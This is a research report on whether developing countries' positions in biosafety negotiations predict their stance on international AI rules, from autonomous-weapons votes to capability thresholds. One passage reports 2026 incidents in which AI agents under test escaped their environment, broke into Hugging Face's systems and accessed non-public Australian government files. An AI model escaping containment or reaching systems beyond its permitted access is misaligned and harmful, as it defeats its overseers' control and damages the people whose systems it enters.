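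The Protocol's import rules apply only to shipments of LMOs. If a company in the United States designs a soil microbe with AI and sends live samples to Kenya, Kenyan officials can demand an assessment under their own law. If the company instead emails the sequence to a partner in Nairobi, who orders the DNA and builds the microbe there, no LMO crosses a border and the Protocol's import procedure never begins. Kenya would then have to rely on its domestic rules for laboratories and releases. Companies could already do this with sequences designed by people, but AI could make the gap matter more by letting more people produce more designs.

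Benefit-sharing is a second difficulty. Developers train biological AI models on many sequences from plants, animals and microbes, often from tropical countries. A generated sequence may not match any of these, so a country cannot easily show that the product came from its biodiversity. The fund that governments agreed on in Cali avoids part of this problem, because companies are supposed to contribute a share of profits or revenue without tracing each sequence to its source. The Cali decision also lists AI services that use sequence data among the sectors that should pay. But payment is voluntary, and two years later the fund was nearly empty, according to *COP17* (2026), a summary by the British climate news site Carbon Brief.

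The campaigners also argue that regulators will find AI designs harder to assess, because even the developers may be unable to explain why a model chose a particular sequence. The Protocol's method, which compares a modified organism with the unmodified one it came from, works well for maize with one extra gene but is less informative for a genome with thousands of unfamiliar changes. Under the Nairobi draft, the new expert group would have been asked to identify suitable "baselines and comparators", which would be useful for assessing both AI designs and other heavily altered organisms.

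There are good arguments against giving the subject to the CBD. Regulators can test what an organism does without knowing how its designer arrived at the sequence. The CBD has little authority over software, and the United States, where many of the models originate, has not joined. Other bodies also deal with parts of the problem, and the Nairobi draft names the World Health Organization, the Biological Weapons Convention and an industry group that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The paragraph asking the CBD's secretariat to map such overlaps had no brackets, so delegates seem to have agreed that duplication was a concern.

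They had not agreed on how much of AI the experts should cover. One option was "artificial intelligence and computational biology". A narrower one covered only the convergence of these with synthetic biology, which would probably have excluded AI uses such as monitoring wildlife. Another part of the draft included the option of "one subject only", in which case conservation uses might have been chosen instead of AI.

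The action plan, by contrast, included AI among the computing facilities that countries might develop for their own research, and this passage was not in dispute. Developing countries could therefore want both access to AI for biology and an assessment of its dangers, as many had with biotechnology in 1992.

### The Yerevan decision

The COP met in Yerevan, Armenia, from 19 to 31 October 2026. Governments adopted nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology and one on assessing the risks of LMOs, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The press release gives no details of either decision. Carbon Brief's summary has sections on ten formal negotiating topics, not including synthetic biology.

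Neither account therefore establishes whether the parties created the expert group, revived horizon scanning or kept AI as a topic. The Nairobi draft cannot settle the matter, because one version of paragraph 8 would have set up the group and the other stated that a new group "is not necessary" at present. The parties could have followed either version, or postponed the question while the secretariat reviewed all work on synthetic biology since 2010. The draft scheduled that review for the COP after next, which would normally fall in 2030.

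The negotiating rules favoured opponents of a new expert group, because the group set up in 2024 had delivered its report and the expert work would end without consensus on a successor. Supporters had some leverage, since the action plan also needed their consent and the African Group wanted the plan. A group limited to a single topic would have been an obvious compromise, though this is an inference from the draft.

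The outcome on funding is clearer, and it affects what the African Group had asked for. Carbon Brief reports that developed countries missed their target of at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025, and that delegates pointed to a 27 per cent fall in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030. The convention's press release lists nearly $2 billion in new funding, including $560 million linked to the Global Environment Facility, which the draft action plan names as a possible source of support. These sums are for biodiversity in general, so training regulators in synthetic biology would have to compete for them with protecting forests and species.

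## What developing countries have asked for on AI, 2023 to 2026

Under the CBD, AI was only one possible topic for an expert group. Developing countries have said much more about AI in the UN's disarmament and development meetings. Most of them want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. On civilian AI, they have mainly asked for access, money and training. Few of their governments have taken a position on the most capable systems, which capability thresholds would limit.

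### Who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Pakistan was the first government to call for a ban, in 2013. By 2020 thirty governments had done so, all from developing countries except Austria and the Holy See.

Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now want it to prohibit some of them outright and restrict how armies use the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose proposal has shaped the debate, would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people.

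Regional groups took up the demand. In February 2023 more than 30 countries endorsed the Belén Communiqué at a Latin American and Caribbean conference in Costa Rica, according to *Adoption of UN Resolution Marks a Historic Milestone*, a page from Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that campaigns for disarmament. The Caribbean Community issued its own declaration that September, and West African states followed at a conference in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. In March 2026 the African Group spoke in favour of a legally binding instrument.

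In committee in November 2023, India, Mali and Niger voted against the first General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. The only other votes against came from Russia and Belarus. Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, China and North Korea abstained, according to *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, a summary by CADE, a project on civil society and digital policy.

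Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) notes that China, India, Iran and Türkiye have invested heavily in autonomous weapons. India has also argued that a treaty would be premature. Mali and Niger have no comparable industry, but their military governments had moved close to Russia, which probably explains their votes better than investment does.

The split over autonomous weapons resembles the one over modified crops in 1999, when developing countries that exported the technology opposed strict rules on it. Most developing countries don't make autonomous weapons and can more easily imagine facing them than using them. They also give up little by agreeing to a ban, since the weapons offer them nothing comparable to a malaria treatment or a better harvest.

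Some governments have given moral reasons too. After voting for the 2023 resolution, Egypt's delegate argued that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

### The General Assembly votes

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Each resolution goes first to the First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. The figures below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

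| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Set up talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Asked for a draft "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Vote normally held in December | Called for negotiation of an instrument |

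The committee figures for 2023 come from CADE. Those for later years come from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2024 and 2025 totals come from the Assembly's own records, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024 and 2025).

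The resolutions went from asking for a report in 2023 to calling for negotiations by October 2026, and almost the same number of governments voted in favour. These votes are still a weak commitment, because the resolutions are not binding and some governments that supported them do not want a binding treaty.

Automated Decision Research, a monitoring group that works with the campaign, counted 130 states that had expressed support for a binding instrument by September 2026 (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Only 76 had said they were ready to negotiate on the text then under discussion, and a few of those had not yet called for a binding instrument. The 130 include rich countries such as Austria and Ireland, so the total does not measure developing-country opinion alone.

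A related vote shows that support depends on the weapon. In 2025 the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems that use AI. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The United Nations lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic among those that voted against. None of the three has nuclear weapons, so the text would have required nothing of them, and they more likely voted to align with a nuclear power than to protect their own interest in the technology.

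### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The General Assembly can decide by vote, but governments have drafted the rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, as the CBD does. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians and soldiers indiscriminately. Since 2024 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), chaired by the Netherlands, has worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair has revised after each session.

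Brazil has led the effort to turn the draft into a treaty. In September 2025 it told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) stressed that the text took account of the Convention's existing protocols, which are binding. A year later 47 countries supported an updated version. The African Group separately called the text "a sufficient foundation for negotiations".

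African states mostly spoke through their group. In March 2026, Automated Decision Research listed the countries that spoke five times or more. The list includes Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, India, Mexico, Pakistan and Panama, but no African country. Joint statements let small delegations register a position on the overall result, but they are less useful in a dispute about the wording of one paragraph, where a delegate has to respond at once. In the Cartagena talks, Egziabher did this for African countries.

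Citizen Digital, a Kenyan news site, reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* that all 128 parties agreed on the expert group's text in early September 2026. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

The parties then had to decide at a review conference in November whether to start treaty negotiations. Brazil, Mexico and Panama proposed starting them, along with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a report by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press based partly on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

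The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Governments will develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), from the Turkish broadcaster Anews. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, since the parties had only discussed the subject for the previous ten years. The Red Cross regretted that governments had missed the chance to start negotiating a binding treaty. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, described the agreement as watered down.

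A few countries that make the weapons thus held up what a large majority wanted, as the Miami Group did in Cartagena in 1999. This time the opponents included Russia as well as the United States, and they agreed to continue the process instead of ending the meeting without a result. Supporters of a treaty could still turn to the General Assembly, which could start negotiations by majority vote. The resulting treaty would be strict but would probably bind few of the countries that make the weapons, the same trade-off that importing countries faced over modified crops.

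### Access to civilian AI

In civilian matters, developing countries have mostly worried about being left out. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote its first general resolution on AI, proposed by the United States. In it, governments called on each other to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The African Group had rejected "refrain from" as wording for gene drives, but no developing country blocked it here. The phrase applied to systems that violate rights, so it did not restrict any technology that African governments particularly wanted.

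In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, proposed by China and co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. It encourages governments and other donors to help developing countries with training, infrastructure and technology, and calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment. That clause matters to China, which faces American restrictions on advanced chips. The resolution mentions safety and ethics as general principles, but it applies only to non-military AI and sets no limits on what anyone may build.

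The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which ministers endorsed the same month, is more detailed. Its five focus areas are gaining the benefits of AI, building capabilities, minimising risks, attracting investment and cooperating. On risks, it deals mainly with potential harms to Africans from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, disinformation, job losses and the misuse of data. Its first phase, in 2025 and 2026, concentrates on national strategies, governance and raising money. African governments followed it with a summit in Kigali in April 2025, where they proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

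Larger coalitions of developing countries have asked for similar things. At its Havana summit in September 2023, the Group of 77 and China rejected "technological monopolies" in a declaration on science and technology, of which AI was a small part. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a separate statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro. They wanted the UN to lead on global rules, and they defended each country's right to develop and regulate AI for itself.

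India hosted the next global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had concentrated on safety, but in New Delhi safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes. The others included skills, inclusion, science, economic growth and wider access to computing power. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration.

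| Text | Access and development | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, 2024 | Almost all of the operative text | General principles of safety and ethics; military AI excluded |
| African Union strategy, 2024 | Four of five focus areas, including cooperation | One focus area, on minimising risks |
| BRICS statement, 2025 | National control, fair markets, sharing of technology | Mainly data protection, fair payment for content, and bias |
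| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Six of seven themes | One theme, on safe and trusted AI; voluntary |

Counting themes is a crude measure, because a single paragraph can contain a strict rule. None of these texts sets a capability level at which a developer would have to stop. But setting one was not their purpose, and the New Delhi summit also had to produce a declaration that the United States would sign.

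National strategies show the same priorities, at least on biology. *Risky Business*, by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, examined 141 countries in the Global South and found that 27 per cent, about 38, had a national AI strategy. None of the strategies addressed the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither did the African Union's draft policy or the guide to AI governance of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The research predates the Paris summit of February 2025, so more countries may have strategies now. NTI also noted that rich countries, where companies develop most of the models, had taken only initial steps.

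NTI urged developing countries to press for strong regulation in the countries that build the models, as long as the regulation does not hold back uses in health care. Most of them would find this advice easy to follow, since the rules would apply to companies elsewhere, but few governments appear to have followed it.

### Red lines, pauses and thresholds

Some developing countries accepted language on extreme risks at the early AI summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

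The clearest commitment on thresholds came in Seoul in May 2024, when ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on identifying the levels at which the risks of advanced AI would be severe without adequate safeguards. The signatories included eight developing countries (Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda). By signing, they accepted that governments should help decide where thresholds belong. China attended but did not sign. The ministers set no level and did not say who would enforce one.

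Governments hoped to make progress on thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the statement there contained none. China, India and Brazil signed it, and the United States and Britain refused. The New Delhi summit moved even further from thresholds. Companies had promised them at Seoul, but in New Delhi they mainly promised to share information about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. India and many other developing countries had good reason to want the language testing, because a model that is safe and accurate in English may be neither in Hausa or Bengali.

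In November 2024, Kenya became the only African member of an international network of government institutes that test advanced AI. Membership lets Kenya take part in discussions of how to measure dangerous abilities, but it does not mean Kenya supports a particular limit on AI.

Campaigners have asked for much more than governments have. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed it, including Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI are too dangerous to permit, and on how to enforce the ban. Their examples included systems that can copy themselves without permission and giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

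Neither Ressa's signature nor Santos's committed a government. The same is true of the thousands of individual signatures on an October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Such a ban is strong precaution in the sense used in the biosafety debates. No developing-country government is known to have endorsed either text or called for a pause in developing the most capable systems.

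Several leaders have nonetheless asked, in more general terms, for binding rules on AI. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, urged the Council to support international regulation of AI and equitable access to it, according to allAfrica's *Somali President Urges Global AI Regulations At UN Security Council Debate*. Pakistan's defence minister argued at the same debate that AI without human control could destabilise the world, and that the UN Charter and international law must fully govern its military uses, according to Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025).

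Both leaders were talking about AI in general or about its use by armies. Neither identified a level of ability at which a developer should stop, so it is hard to tell whether they would have supported such a limit.

### The UN dialogue in Geneva

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 members and reviews evidence about AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others. Developing countries had wanted such bodies to be at the UN, where they all have a seat, because the countries with the leading AI companies had mostly met in smaller groups. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

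The UN held an opening event for the dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, during a series of meetings on AI that Klare (2025) described in the Arms Control Today article *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The first full session was due in Geneva in July 2026. Governments had designed it to end in a summary by the two co-chairs instead of a negotiated agreement, so it could not adopt a threshold or any other rule. Military uses were outside its remit.

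We found no record of a developing country asking in Geneva for limits on the most capable systems, or opposing them there. This is weak evidence that none did, because delegates may well have raised the subject in speeches that the press didn't cover.

### After the incidents of 2026

Several security failures in 2026 gave governments a reason to comment. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to "AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful" in Singapore's *Business Times*.

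Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, said that week that "quite a number of states are now quite concerned", according to the Irish news site The Journal (*‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*). He did not list them. No statement by a developing country about either incident was found, apart from China's general calls for more regulation.

On 23 September 2026 France chaired a Security Council meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. Sam Altman of OpenAI told governments that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio,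 who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel, warned that no member could contain the threat alone.

The American adviser Michael Kratsios rejected a global regulator, telling the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted the UN to help countries build their own expertise. Many developing countries have asked for the same help, but they usually want international rules as well. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency procedures and cooperation across borders.

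China counts as a developing country in UN negotiations, but it also builds some of the most capable AI systems, so its position is little evidence of what countries that only import them want. Seven of the Council's ten elected members in 2026 belong to the Group of 77: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. They probably spoke at the meeting, since Council members were due to speak after the briefings and two of the seven had argued for regulation a year before. News coverage quoted none of them, and no text of their remarks was found.

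The UN Security Council had met on AI before, in 2023 and 2024, but had never adopted binding rules (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, The Korea Times, 2026). Any permanent member can veto a binding decision. In the same week, the United States and China discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Countries that only use American or Chinese models would have no part in it, even though an incident can reach a government that had nothing to do with the test, as happened when agents got into Australian files.

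Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the meeting that his company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools were more restricted. A government that relies on imported AI might similarly worry that limits meant to stop attackers would also leave its own defenders without help. But this was one company's experience, and no developing country is on record as citing it as an argument against safeguards.

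### What the public thinks

Surveys find that people in poorer countries are often more optimistic about AI than people in rich ones. Most of the survey questions are about everyday products, and the results do not show what governments want.

The Pew Research Center surveyed about 28,000 adults in 24 countries in early 2025 and another 3,600 in the United States. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Across countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned and 16 per cent more excited. Income was a poor guide to concern. About half of adults were more concerned in the United States and Italy, but also in Brazil, and the lowest share, 16 per cent, was in South Korea, a rich country.

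In Pew's survey, awareness of AI tended to be higher in richer countries. Around half of adults in Germany, France, Japan and the United States had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and several other middle-income countries, so these samples include people without internet access.

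Ipsos found a larger gap in 2024, when it surveyed 23,685 adults online in 32 countries. In China, 83 per cent agreed that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks", as did 80 per cent in Indonesia and 77 per cent in Thailand, compared with 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as Indonesia and India are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing the well-connected middle class in countries like Indonesia with the general public in countries like the Netherlands.

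People who are optimistic about AI may still want it regulated. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people online in 47 countries around the end of 2024. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones. Across the whole sample, 70 per cent thought that AI needed regulation.

All three surveys took place before the incidents of 2026, and none included a question on whether companies should have to stop once their AI reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Kenyans who had heard little about AI in early 2025 would have had no settled view on this, just as Nairobi shoppers in 2003 had none on genetically modified maize.

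## Would the pattern carry over to AI capability thresholds?

### The case for stricter thresholds and the case for looser ones

In 1999 most developing countries expected to import modified seed that they had few scientists to test, so they wanted sellers to ask permission first and to supply the evidence. Many of them are in a similar position with advanced AI. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) describes how a few Northern countries design systems that companies deploy worldwide, while regulators in Southeast Asia lack the means to evaluate a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Such a regulator has good reason to want the developer to prove that a model is safe. A capability threshold would require that proof, and most developing countries have no frontier developers of their own that would have to comply.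 Where AI has come to a vote, on autonomous weapons, most of them have supported binding rules. If they took the same position on thresholds, their participation would make the text stricter.

The opposing argument is that developing countries wanted strict biosafety rules under conditions that have since changed. Tsioumani and Rabitz point out that in the 1990s most of them did little or no biotechnology research, so they stood to lose from a technology that mainly helped large exporters. Brazil, China and India have since built major industries, and the African Union has shifted its focus to developing the technology. By 2018 the African Group was defending each government's right to permit gene drives. AI reached the UN's agenda after this change, and most developing countries came to the talks asking for access, money and training. A rule that kept capable models from their hospitals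 and companies would conflict with those requests.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish between two kinds of limit that a threshold could trigger. A training limit would require a developer to stop training a model until it has adequate safeguards, so it would bind only the few states where frontier developers work. An access limit would restrict who may use a finished model, or for what, and would bind everyone who wants to use it, including a clinic in Lusaka.

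### Earlier comparisons

Several writers have compared biotechnology with AI, mostly to find lessons for rich countries. *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* compares GMOs with AI as two largely American technologies that most scientists and officials considered safe while some critics warned of planet-wide disaster. IDM's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* proposes Australia's gene technology regulator as a model, because the country's planned AI rules would let developers decide for themselves whether a system is high risk. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* draws on the governance of genome editing, and the forum post *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* draws on a manual for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. *Exploring the precautionary principle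 in AI development* lists both GMOs and nuclear power as analogies.

Australia shows that a country's domestic rules may not predict its diplomacy. It has regulated gene technology strictly for more than twenty years, yet it belonged to the Miami Group and never signed the Cartagena Protocol.

None of these works examines what developing countries would want. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) come closest in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* They argue that countries of the global South have often reshaped treaties that others started, and could do the same with rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. They also warn that these governments might support "less strenuous international rules" if they come to see highly capable AI as crucial for development. Their cases are nuclear weapons, climate change and drug patents, so the comparison with biosafety below has no direct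 precedent among these works, and the choice of conditions is a matter of judgement.

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, complain that proposals for AI institutions rely on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies". One way to avoid this is to list the conditions that seem to have made developing countries strict or permissive on biosafety, then check whether each applies to AI.

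### Six conditions

The table gives the biosafety side, using the two cases in which African governments took opposite positions.

| Condition | Modified crops, 1999 | Gene drives, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Importers, especially where crops have wild relatives | Every country the insects reach |
| Who expects the gain? | Mainly exporters and seed companies | Countries with malaria |
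| Can a country refuse at the border? | Yes | No |
| Does a rich market reward strictness? | Europe, or so governments believed | No |
| Is there a bloc with expert negotiators? | The Like-Minded Group, with Egziabher | The African Group, with an African Union report to draw on |
| Do producers need the bloc's agreement? | Partly, because they need its buyers | Yes, to release the insects there |
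| Result | Demand for strict rules | African Group opposed a halt |

**Who bears the harm.** Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how institutions use it. A credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers, or a medical translator that fails in an untested language, can do harm without dangerous capabilities. Orembo accepts that model risks deserve attention but thinks deployment risks already threaten many more African livelihoods. A capability threshold would miss nearly all deployment risks. Frontier harms could still reach Africa, since a hacking tool or an engineered disease can easily cross borders. AI resembles gene drives on this condition, except that a threshold doesn't address the harms people notice first.

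**Who expects the gain.** Tsioumani explains that biotechnology companies concentrated on a few crops suited to rich countries' farms, so the technology seemed to be more about private profit than public good. Developing countries expect more from AI, so in this respect it looks much more like gene drives than modified maize. The World Bank claimed in August 2026 that AI could let them make a hundred years' progress in ten, provided they moved fast to improve electricity supply, internet access and training. A month earlier the International Monetary Fund had estimated that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years, under the right circumstances. Both figures appear in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The second is far lower, but negotiators act on what their governments hope for, and many leaders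 are hopeful. Angola's president, João Lourenço, told the General Assembly that AI could transform education, health care and farming, according to The Standard's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules*.

The right to refuse imports, which developing countries fought hardest for in the Cartagena talks, would do little about the dangers that AI capability thresholds are meant to address. Customs officers can hold a ship carrying seed, but a foreign AI service reaches users over the internet, and anyone can copy an openly released model. A government can still license or block a service, or decline to buy an automated welfare system, so national consent offers some protection against deployment risks. It offers almost none against an attack that someone abroad carries out with a foreign model. A cautious government therefore has a reason to want limits where developers build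 the models.

Some African governments feared that planting modified crops would cost them European customers, which gave them a commercial reason to be strict. Apart from China, few developing countries sell AI models to Europe, so most have no comparable sales to protect. Several do supply workers who label data and rate models' answers to help train the models, and Abungu and colleagues worry that governments might keep labour law lax to hold on to this work. Europe is also becoming less keen on strict rules in biotechnology. Tsioumani and Rabitz note that the EU is considering deregulating some genome-edited crops. Developing countries would gain even less from strictness in Washington, where President Trump has called the dangers of AI a "hoax".

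**Is there a bloc with expert negotiators?** Interest in AI is growing quickly. According to the General Assembly's president, five delegations raised AI in its annual debate four years ago, and 128 did in September 2026. Many developing countries also agree that they should have a part in writing the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that they could not be "mere recipients" of standards they had not adequately helped to shape. Kenya wants them to be "co-authors, not mere rule-takers". South Africa asked the General Assembly to commit to developing a global framework (Whitehead 2026, *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*).

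That common position addresses who should decide but not what they should decide. At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July, a Pakistani delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and Costa Rica's science minister observed that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure. In Orembo's account, neither proposed a threshold. The delegates also have many meetings to cover. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, counts four bodies with overlapping agendas that met in Geneva that month. One of them, a new commission of the UN's telecommunication agency, has Rwanda's president as co-chair and more policymakers from Africa than from any other region. Such seats are valuable, but Egziabher built his expertise by working through one draft, clause by clause,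 over several years, and negotiators have no comparable draft on civilian AI thresholds.

**Whether producers need the bloc's agreement.** The farm exporters wanted to sell to customers in importing countries, but in 1999 they could still walk away from the talks. AI developers don't need any developing country's permission to train a model in Texas. Abungu and colleagues suggest four sources of influence: supercomputers, data centres, the skill to adapt openly released models, and the workers who rate answers. India, their main example, had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme by 2023. But a company that India turned away could train its model or hire its workers elsewhere, so several governments would have to act together to use this influence. Large countries have more power over access to their markets. If India, Brazil and Indonesia jointly refused to allow a product, the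 company could lose hundreds of millions of potential users.

AI is more like gene drives in 2018 than modified crops in 1999 in how much developing countries expect to gain from it, how hard it is to stop at the border, and the lack of a rich market that rewards strictness. Developing countries are also less prepared to act as a bloc than in either case, and have less power over AI developers than they had over gene drive researchers. Even so, they might not loosen any threshold, because the African Group in 2018 was defending its members' freedom to use a technology at home, and most of those countries would not lose that freedom under a limit on AI training.

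### What to expect on training and on access

Most developing countries would probably accept a limit on AI training, and many would support it. They would give up little directly and gain some protection from a danger they cannot keep out. They would probably also ask for exemptions. In the 2015 climate talks, India argued that rich countries should make the deepest emissions cuts and that poorer ones needed room to grow. Under the Paris Agreement, developed countries should lead with absolute cuts across their economies, while developing countries are only encouraged to move in that direction. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) already criticizes AI governance for not reflecting the principle of differentiated responsibility. A training limit that followed this principle might bind American companies immediately and developers in Brazil or India ten years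 later.

That arrangement would be fair in one sense, but it would be dangerous because a company could move its training to an exempt country and produce exactly the model the limit was meant to prevent. By comparison, a country that postpones its emission cuts adds somewhat to global warming. The developing countries with the greatest AI ambitions would have the strongest interest in an exemption. India, which voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons while investing in them, would be an obvious candidate. China would have to be treated as a producer.

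The prediction that developing countries would support a training limit depends on what their governments believe about future models. If they think development will come from spreading today's models and adapting them to local languages, a limit would do little to hinder it. If they think it will come from much more capable future models, a limit would delay it, and Abungu and colleagues would be right to expect less strenuous rules. Some governments might also suspect that a limit would protect the leading companies, since the Group of 77 has rejected "technological monopolies". No developing-country government has taken a public position on a training limit, so this prediction is tentative.

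On access limits, it is easier to predict that developing countries would want looser rules, with each government deciding for itself. Patents on medicines are a close parallel. A WTO agreement of the 1990s required countries to protect patents, including drug patents, for at least 20 years. During the AIDS epidemic the African Group, with Brazil, India and others, pressed for a reading of the agreement that put public health first. In 2001 WTO members confirmed that a government could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. In 2003 they let countries that could not make drugs import such copies. The patent rules stayed in force, but the African Group obtained exceptions wide enough to treat patients.

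Developing countries would probably seek similar exceptions to an AI access limit. A health ministry might want a restricted biology model for vaccine research, and a central bank might want a restricted hacking model to test its defences. Even a limit on only the largest models would raise the problem, because NTI warns that the computing power behind a model does not necessarily correspond to its biological danger, and small models can be risky too. Regulators who took that warning seriously would extend controls to smaller tools, which universities in poorer countries are more likely to be able to run.

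They would want stricter rules on deployment, where Orembo sees most of the present harm. A duty to test a medical system in Hausa before selling it in Nigeria, or a right to appeal against an automated denial of welfare, would fit what African governments have asked for. Such rules would make AI governance stricter without affecting any capability threshold.

### A check against solar geoengineering

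Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. It is a useful check because African governments have taken nearly the opposite position on it from their earlier one on gene drives.

In August 2023 African environment ministers called for "a global governance mechanism for non-use" of solar geoengineering, according to *Statements of Public Agencies*, a collection on a campaign website. African countries took the demand to the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in February 2024, where Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu supported it. In July 2025 the ministers stated their "unequivocal rejection" of the technology, citing environmental, ethical and geopolitical risks, and asked for a General Assembly resolution. ETC Group's *Victory at AMCEN!* (2025) reported that no African country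 challenged the statement, though the group had lobbied for it at the meeting. Hassan's *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?* (2025) objected that civil society had been largely absent.

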